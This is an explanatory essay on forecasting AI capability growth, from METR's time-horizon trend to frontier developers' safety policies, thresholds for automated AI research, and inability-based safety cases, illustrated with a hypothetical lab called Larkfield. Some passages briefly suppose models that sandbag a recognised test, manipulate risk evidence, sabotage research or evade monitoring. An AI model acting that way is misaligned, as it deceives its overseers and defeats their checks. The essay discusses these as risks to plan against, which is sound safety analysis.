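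Careful forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, with AI completing eight-hour programming tasks at a 50 per cent success rate by August, but progress was only somewhat faster than before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in July 2026 that events had so far moved at about 75 per cent of the pace in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress.

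### Todd's diagnosis

Todd blames his low forecasts on two mistakes. One was that he hadn't fully appreciated that when AI improves steadily on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark is the same size as a rise from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. A forecaster who sees a score go from 2 to 4 per cent in a year and assumes a steady gain of two points a year will expect a score of 10 to be followed by 12 rather than 20. Todd works with such curves professionally, but he showed the same exponential growth bias as the people in Wagenaar's experiments.

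The rule works only for low scores, because a score of 60 per cent cannot double. Near the top, it is better to measure progress by the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Going from 50 to 67 per cent doubles the odds, and so does going from 90 to about 95. Progress at either end of a benchmark can therefore be as fast as progress in the middle, even if it looks slower in percentage points.

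His other mistake was about which trend to extend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. That is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but errors about the pace compound quickly. An ability that doubles every seven months grows about elevenfold in two years, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

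Forecasters can also overcorrect, however. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. By March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. In November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is loose, but the January forecast now looks fairly accurate.

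### METR's trend

Cotra's forecast was in units of METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure. They timed people on a set of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and p is the chance the model completes it. The function σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ) rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time, so h is its time horizon. β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

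If log h rises in a straight line with a model's release date, the horizon is growing exponentially. METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. Greenblatt's figures show the doubling time falling from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which multiplies the horizon by ten in a year.

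Planners can trust METR's doubling time more than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, since some tasks have few successful human attempts or none. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, because that would distort the measured differences in length between tasks. The public data are not enough to tell whether this happened.

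Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also needn't be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has a unit that represents the same amount anywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for warming, so it is hard to establish either that AI is "improving exponentially" or that it is "hitting a wall". This is a fair objection to treating the curve as a measure of intelligence, but it matters less to a planner who assumes AI can't do a particular kind of task and only needs to know when it will be able to.

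### The curve that bent in June 2025

Exponential growth eventually ends, often as a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential, bends at an inflection point and flattens. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that a sigmoid fitted METR's data at least as well as an exponential. They fitted h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂) to the 15 leading models in the data, where d is the release date and γ is the level at which the curve flattens. The best fit put the inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had also tried a sigmoid and found an inflection far in the future.

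METR and Ge and colleagues got such different answers from much the same data partly because they measured errors differently. METR fitted its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for an old model as for a new one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so a miss of one hour on a recent model outweighs almost any error on the early models, whose horizons were seconds or minutes. Their fit therefore depends mainly on the last few points.

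The single sigmoid failed as a forecast almost at once. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and perhaps an hour and a half by June, so this curve should have flattened at about three hours. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours in January 2026, and by November the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

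The paper also makes a more careful argument that is harder to refute. It models ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step, each following its own sigmoid. By its estimate, the basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. While one technology levels off, a newer one can keep the product growing, so overall ability looks exponential until breakthroughs stop arriving. Ge and colleagues say that data alone can't rule out either view, and that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were.

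They were right about the fragility, but METR's first forecast turned out to be too low rather than too high. A doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025 gives about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of what METR then measured. Growth since June 2026 may have come from another breakthrough, or from reasoning having more room to improve than the fit implied, and the horizon data can't distinguish between the two.

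### Why early data cannot locate the top

Suppose a horizon would follow the exponential curve E if nothing held it back, and K is its ceiling. The sigmoid is then

h = E / (1 + E/K)

While E is much smaller than K, the fraction E/K is close to zero and h is almost exactly E. The ceiling has hardly any effect on the early data, so nobody can read it from them. The table follows a horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every four months, with three different ceilings. (The numbers are invented.)

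| Month | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 24 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 32 | 256 | 204 | 72 |

The two ceilings differ by a factor of ten, but at month 16 the horizons differ by only about 12 per cent. The 12-hour estimate that impressed Cotra had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With measurements that imprecise, an analyst couldn't tell the columns apart at month 16 and might struggle at month 24. More tasks help, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Better data can show a bend sooner, but they can't reveal a ceiling that is still far above the current level.

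The trend in AI capabilities so far can't justify confidence in either continued exponential growth or a plateau, because even a ceiling not far above the latest model would barely show in the data. A forecaster who wants to be more confident needs reasons beyond the trend itself.

This point is central to Scott Alexander's reply to plateau arguments in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. An epidemiologist can forecast where an epidemic will level off from the number of people left to infect. An engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach their limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, which is where the airspeed record stopped. Without such knowledge, people tend to predict that a trend is about to level off, whenever they make the forecast. Alexander's examples include United Nations projections that repeatedly showed the fall in birth rates about to slow, as well as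 the solar projections and Ge and colleagues' curve.

Alexander proposes Lindy's Law for people who know nothing about what drives a trend. The rule is that a trend will on average last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Under this rule, a trend that is T years old has an x/(T + x) chance of changing within x years. If AI's rapid growth began in 2019, T is seven, and the chance of a change within two years is 2/9, or 22 per cent.

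That figure is sensitive to the starting date. Todd dates the current, faster pace from 2024. If T is therefore two years, there is a 50% chance that this pace changes within the next two years, though the change could be an acceleration. The rule is most useful for showing that an early plateau isn't the most likely outcome, even if we know nothing about what drives the trend. Alexander concludes that anyone who says AI will never reach some worrying level should either present a model of what will stop it or explain why Lindy's Law doesn't apply.

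Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who was about to join Anthropic, was less sure which side had the burden of proof. In Carlini (2025), *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, he thought that both a plateau and AI beyond human experts were possible within five years. No known law limits language models the way physics keeps a hot-air balloon from reaching the moon, and they had passed every limit he had once predicted for them. He still expected something fundamental to get in the way, but admitted he had "no earthly idea" what. His best example of a stall is the American space programme. A forecaster in the 1960s would have extended the trend to Mars, but Congress cut the funding, which no one could have predicted from the engineering record.

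### Tasks that nobody can mark automatically

The case for a limit is stronger for work that requires judgement. METR's trend is measured on tasks with checkable answers, which developers can train models to do by rewarding right answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to other work.

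METR's November update included some tasks of this other kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's staff to use. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR still has too few such tasks to estimate a trend.

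The gap looks larger inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their employees' use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the models handled real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses, and the METR-based estimates are extrapolations.

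If these figures are about right, anyone who reads METR's chart as a measure of ordinary research work is badly overestimating AI. But the figures describe a lag rather than a ceiling. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace on METR's chart. Naam also finds that the real-work horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the chart from June to October, which would make the lag longer. Five months at one company is a short record, but a planner whose assumed limit depends on judgement should watch the real-work horizon more closely than FrontierMath.

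### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, would expect a gap like Naam's. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates progress in AI methods from product development and from adoption by people and firms. Methods can improve in months, but they think the other two stages take decades, because firms have to reorganise their work and because, in hospitals or on roads, each round of learning from mistakes is slow and costly.

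Electricity is their main historical example. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, dynamos had barely affected productivity, because the gains came only once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines. The same kind of feedback taught the program AlphaZero chess in hours but took more than two decades to improve self-driving cars. Generative AI looks similar so far. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used it, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

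This fits the forecasting record well. Forecasters underestimated benchmark results but were right about GDP, and Hinton was wrong about a profession. The revenue figures fit less well, because customers' spending on AI has grown much faster than even enthusiasts predicted. Todd notes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

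Narayanan and Kapoor don't propose a capability limit, however. They write that they are not claiming AI progress will stop at the level they describe and that they don't know what comes after it, so their essay has what this reference calls a declared scope. They argue that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment, so slow adoption gives society time to respond no matter how quickly the methods improve.

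That helps with only some plans. A labour ministry planning for job losses can reasonably count on years of gradual change. Larkfield can't count on them for the model in its own laboratory, because staff there may start using it the day training ends. A thief who copies the weights doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy either.

### Slowing down and stopping

Many well-informed people expect AI progress to slow. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once the training method behind the speed-up took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. That slowdown had not appeared by November, since METR's doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments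 could still hold back AI-driven research later, although AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without hitting that limit.

Suppose they are right, and suppose Larkfield's safeguards fail once a model can complete, half the time, research engineering tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings.

| Horizon doubles every | Time until it reaches 167 hours |
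| --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 9 months |
| 7 months | 18 months |
| 14 months | 3 years |
| 28 months | 6 years |

Even if progress slowed to a quarter of its present speed, the plan would still fail in about three years. It can hold indefinitely only if growth ends within the next 2.6 doublings, and none of the arguments for a slowdown implies that it will. METR's horizons are uncertain by more than one doubling in either direction, so Larkfield may have more or less room than the table suggests.

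Evidence of a slowdown is still valuable to Larkfield if its directors use the extra time. Eighteen months instead of nine could be enough to devise and test the safeguards for a Level 4. If they take the same evidence as a reason to leave the policy at three levels, they are wrongly assuming that slower progress means AI will never need a Level 4.

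## What do company safety policies say about AI above their highest threshold?

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective investors that it had met the highest threshold in its safety policy, roughly the point at which AI doubles the speed of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the statement through three drafts of the company's share prospectus.

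OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also have high thresholds for AI that can do AI research. All three companies revise their policies, so the table dates each version. Anthropic's row comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Policy | Highest threshold for AI research | Response | Beyond it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI | Security research, monitoring of all critical AI development, alignment tests, published risk reports | No higher threshold, and no guarantee of safety |
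| OpenAI, April 2025 | AI improves itself without people, shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 speed | Halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | No higher threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Strong security for the weights, and a safety case before wide use | No higher threshold |

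None of these thresholds has an upper limit, so the same rule covers a model that can only just replace Anthropic's researchers and a model far more capable than any human researcher. Similarly, Larkfield's staff would apply Level 3 to everything above it.

OpenAI's rule is the strictest on paper. Its 2025 framework sets out its scope and the company's intention to halt development, but doesn't describe the safeguards that would allow development to resume. If the company keeps to this, work stops when there is no rule for continuing, which is a much safer default than Larkfield's. But the framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Progress could also run at four times its 2024 speed without meeting the fivefold test.

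### The plan to define higher levels later

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, used AI Safety Levels, a numbered scale for models and the safeguards they need. Anthropic committed to writing the tests for each level by the time it had developed models at the level below. For example, it had to define Level 4 before it finished its first Level 3 model. The policy therefore required Anthropic to plan only one level ahead, not to foresee the distant future.

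Anthropic gave up this commitment in March 2025. It explained that dangerous abilities don't necessarily emerge together, so a model may be near one threshold and far from another. It committed instead to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The explanation is fair, but the new commitment is weaker because a company can reconsider its list without changing the highest threshold.

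The early policy also included a safety margin: Anthropic was to design its tests so that a model that passed them would still be below the threshold after a sixfold increase in effective compute. In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, which remains on the policy's public update page (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the danger minimal because capability was improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

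The new version of the policy no longer specifies a sixfold buffer. That figure is useful only if you know how a sixfold increase changes a model's abilities, and in 2024 nobody knew. This is still largely unknown, as the disputes over METR's time horizons show.

In the same revision, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six months of improvements made after a model's main training run. A fourfold increase in effective compute also required new tests. One round had finished three days late, and Anthropic thought the short schedule was leading its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step.

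Better tests were probably worth a longer wait in 2024, but waiting is riskier when models improve faster. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, it grows threefold in six months, and a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows ninefold in six months and the buffer lasts about five, so a company that tested only every six months could use up the whole buffer between tests. The fourfold rule would require a new round of tests after about four months, if the company could measure effective compute accurately.

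### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment in its old form.

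Anthropic gives two reasons. First, it argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for. Second, it says it can't give highly specific detail in advance about which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough.

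Anthropic's history supports the second reason. Its 2023 policy had a threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive without human help. By October 2024 the company had decided that models at that level would not need the stronger safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster. If Anthropic had also written detailed rules in 2023 for the models of 2026, many of those rules would probably have been wrong.

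The current policy therefore has two columns of responses. One describes what Anthropic plans to do by itself, and the other describes what it thinks every developer should do. At the highest threshold, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument for each of these claims:

- No group of users, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the models or stealing their weights.
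- The same holds for malicious employees with the fullest access. Controls have to cover everyone up to the chief executive.
- The models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own.

These requirements don't depend on an assumed capability limit. Like a safety engineer's cap on fatal accidents, they apply to a machine of any power. The required argument gets harder to make as AI gets stronger, and a developer that can't make it may not proceed. Anthropic also warns that by then AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence, so the argument would need to meet very high standards of proof.

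Anthropic plans to follow a different column, which lists projects, and doesn't promise to follow this one. It will fund "moonshot" research into protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers. It will log every critical activity in its AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or models. It will test its models' behavior systematically, partly by examining their internal workings. It also plans for its own testers to become better at defeating its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programmes, who earn rewards for finding flaws.

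All of this is worth doing, but some of it gives less protection as models improve. An AI that searches logs has to recognise what a more capable AI is doing. A company could meet the standard of outperforming bug-bounty participants, who are people using whatever AI tools they have, and still be far behind a model that outperforms all of them. Anthropic acknowledges this gap, writing that it can't unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

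Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds, or ones that are easier to measure, with milder responses, but it doesn't mention adding a later one.

### What "double the rate of progress" means

Anthropic's highest threshold can be met in two ways. The simpler one is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires several things at once:

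- Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate that it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The rate is also twice the fastest that it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research or engineering is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
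- If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce still greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of *g* in a year, it grows by *g*² at double the rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, so *g* is 9 and doubling the rate gives 81. Doubling *g* to get 18 would be the same mistake that people made in Wagenaar's experiments.

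Doubling the rate of progress is also harder than doubling researchers' productivity. If every researcher at Larkfield could do twice as much work but the company had no more computers, many would have to wait to run their experiments. Anthropic made this distinction explicit in April 2026 because some readers of the February version had thought the threshold was about productivity.

In July Anthropic changed the definition again, to cover cases where AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual rate because good training data was running out, but AI tools bring it back to normal. AI has then doubled the rate of progress from what it would have been, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because overall progress is no faster than before. The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement,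 in which AI builds better AI faster and faster. Anthropic admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The July definition makes sense for detecting a runaway loop. It works less well as the last threshold in a policy, because models that improve at a steady rate will still eventually reach a level where Anthropic's safeguards fail. A company could automate most of its research and keep advancing at its old pace for years without ever meeting the second part of the threshold. Only the first part, complete replacement, could then trigger the strongest safeguards.

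Anthropic changed the definition twice in four months, just as it was approaching the threshold, which invites suspicion. The April change cleared up an ambiguity, and Anthropic published both changes with its reasons. But the July change excludes a case that the previous wording might have included, so anyone comparing a statement from the spring with one from the autumn has to check which definition each one uses.

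### How Anthropic came to meet the threshold

Since March 2025 the policy had contained two thresholds for AI research, and problems first appeared with the lower one, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6, its latest model, did not reach this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than the company would like.

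Two weeks later the rewrite replaced that threshold with a more demanding one. This gave Anthropic more room, and it looks as though the company moved a threshold it was about to cross. But Anthropic had already decided not to rely on its own judgement about the old threshold. It had promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was close to what the old threshold would have required, and Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 with the announcement.

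The rewritten policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the dangers from all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the first report on automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. Much of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's most important objection was that the argument did not account for the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research well before fully automating it. METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

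According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the second report, in August, again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence. The models scored so close to the maximum on the company's best task-based tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement, so Anthropic had to rely more on the overall pace of progress. Zinner quotes its estimate that leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two.

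METR had access to a private version of the report and to other confidential data. Zinner explains that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. The published statement was accurate because this is less than two, but few readers would have guessed how close to two it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but also thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

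The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to settle the question. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's wider assessment of Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. In the policy's example of ninefold yearly growth, 1.3 times the rate would mean 17-fold growth and three times the rate would mean 729-fold. The example doesn't measure Anthropic's progress, but it shows how much uncertainty there is behind an exact-sounding threshold.

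In the first prospectus for its planned public share sale, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Zinner reports that the company added in the 2 November version that this had already happened. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes another addition from that version, that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration.

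In the 10 November version, according to Zinner, Anthropic went further and determined that it had now met the threshold. It based this on how fast it was advancing overall and the models it expected to build, not on the behavior of its current models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (a document describing the model and its safety tests), Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

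These statements are compatible because the system card covers one model, the prospectus covers the direction of the company's research, and the policy lets Anthropic count an acceleration that it only expects. That rule is sensible because benchmarks measure finished models, so they show faster progress only after the research behind it is over. Waiting for those results would leave Anthropic less time to prepare, and the company admits it has missed an acceleration before.

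But outsiders can't check an expectation. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on Anthropic's website, and the prospectus doesn't identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected speed-up. METR saw much more, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the public still has to take the most important judgement under the policy largely on trust.

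It is also unclear what the determination obliges Anthropic to do. Several duties in the policy depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning it crosses the automated-research threshold. For example, outside experts must review any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. Anthropic has met the threshold but doesn't think any of its released models has crossed it, so some of these duties may not apply yet. Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications".

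### Do the policies match their leaders' forecasts?

In its prospectus, Anthropic names its safety policy and warns investors that the company is meeting the top threshold. It has therefore avoided Larkfield's mistake of telling investors one thing and writing its safety policy for another.

The investors' document also shows how much Anthropic wants to go past the policy's highest threshold. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and notes its claim that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026 and could run as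 millions of copies. Such an AI would be well above the policy's highest threshold.

The highest threshold in Anthropic's policy is automated research. The best evidence about whether AI will stay below it comes from Anthropic itself, which expects that it won't. The policy can still be adequate if Anthropic revises it quickly enough. The company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, but none of them added a threshold above automated research.

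In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of building an AI that works as a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The second goal is close to the 2025 framework's threshold of a superhuman research agent. If OpenAI succeeds, it will have to stop development in early 2028 unless it has specified the missing safeguards by then. The framework sets no deadline for specifying them, but OpenAI could reasonably set one, since it already has a target date for the AI itself.

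Google DeepMind's position is the most consistent, partly because the company has promised less. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, and they openly defer superintelligence to later work. The company's framework stops at about the same level of capability as their research plan. Requiring a safety case also helps, since developers have to address what the particular model can do. But the approach relies on approximate continuity, and if progress became twice as fast, there would be much less time to write the plan for superintelligence.

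### Who would stop, and when?

Anthropic still promises to halt development, but the promise has become heavily conditional. If the company has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will match their precautions, delaying development if necessary.

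The likely case is between those two, with several companies close together and at least one of them unable to show that its models are safe. Anthropic has no obligation to stop in that case. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the policy states that it would strongly consider doing so.

A few people would make the decision. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company carries it out, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, a later draft of the prospectus, the trust can elect and remove the directors who will make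 up a majority of the board. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Anthropic argues that an honest statement of what one company can do is better than a promise it would break under pressure. This argument has considerable merit, because a pledge to halt alone is only as reliable as the company's willingness to let rivals overtake it. Investors now know that Anthropic makes no such pledge. The policy also calls for the company to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are equally risky.

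But every developer can make the same argument about its competitors. If OpenAI and Google also wait for the others to stop, nobody stops, and each company can truthfully say that halting alone would have achieved little. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that no developer knows how to make superintelligence safe, so governments should ban it everywhere. On their view, a company that admits it can't guarantee the safety of its next kind of product has given a reason not to build it. Anthropic makes that admission but concludes that the industry needs common rules and outside bodies to enforce them. Both positions imply that no company can carry out the most important part of the policy above the threshold alone.

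OpenAI's leaders have proposed one way to fill that gap. On 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

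This would restore something like Anthropic's promise of 2023, with the next level always defined in advance, and would extend it to the whole industry. It would also turn the assumed limit into a limit that people enforce. For that, the companies need a measurement that they all accept, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words (strictly, word fragments), it is

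perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so an agreed limit would be a number that no company's models could go below without permission.

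Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, doesn't saturate as quickly as an exam, and doesn't require judging whether an answer is good. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

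Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at programming or research without making it better at predicting the next word of ordinary text. Limiting the computing power used in training wouldn't solve this either. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of recent gains, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

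A company near an agreed perplexity limit could therefore stay within it and still build a model that does research far better than the last one. If Larkfield had signed the agreement, its Level 3 model could become better than all its senior scientists with no change in perplexity, and no one would have to ask whether the scientists could still check the proposals.

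## How long does a safety case hold while models keep improving?

A company that has no safeguards for its next model can still argue that its present one is too weak to do serious harm. This safety case, which rests on the model being unable to cause the harm, is called an *inability argument*. It takes less work to act on than any other kind because, as Shah and colleagues explain, a model without the necessary ability needs no mitigations. They add that Google DeepMind typically uses its tests of dangerous capabilities to make this argument.

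Larkfield's argument for selling its Level 2 model could have five steps:

1. The harm is that a student makes and releases a pathogen.
2. The student can't do the laboratory work alone and needs help with at least seven of its ten stages.
3. Larkfield can't let anyone attempt the real thing, so it tests the model on harmless procedures that take similar skills.
4. The model gives useful help with three stages out of ten.
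5. A student with the model would therefore fail, so Larkfield can sell it.

All five can be true of the Level 2 model and false of its successor. A stronger model may make possible a harm that Larkfield never listed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a language model that has also learned from genetic data and notices biological threats that people miss. The successor may find an easier procedure, so the student needs less help. It may recognise the harmless procedures as a test and do badly on purpose. Its score may also be higher. If it can act without a student, a conclusion about students no longer covers the danger.

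Larkfield has to write out the reasoning that connects the score to safety, because it contains the assumptions that a new model can make false. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found this reasoning missing from a published outline of an inability argument about hacking. The outline put test evidence directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two.

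### A test score is a lower bound

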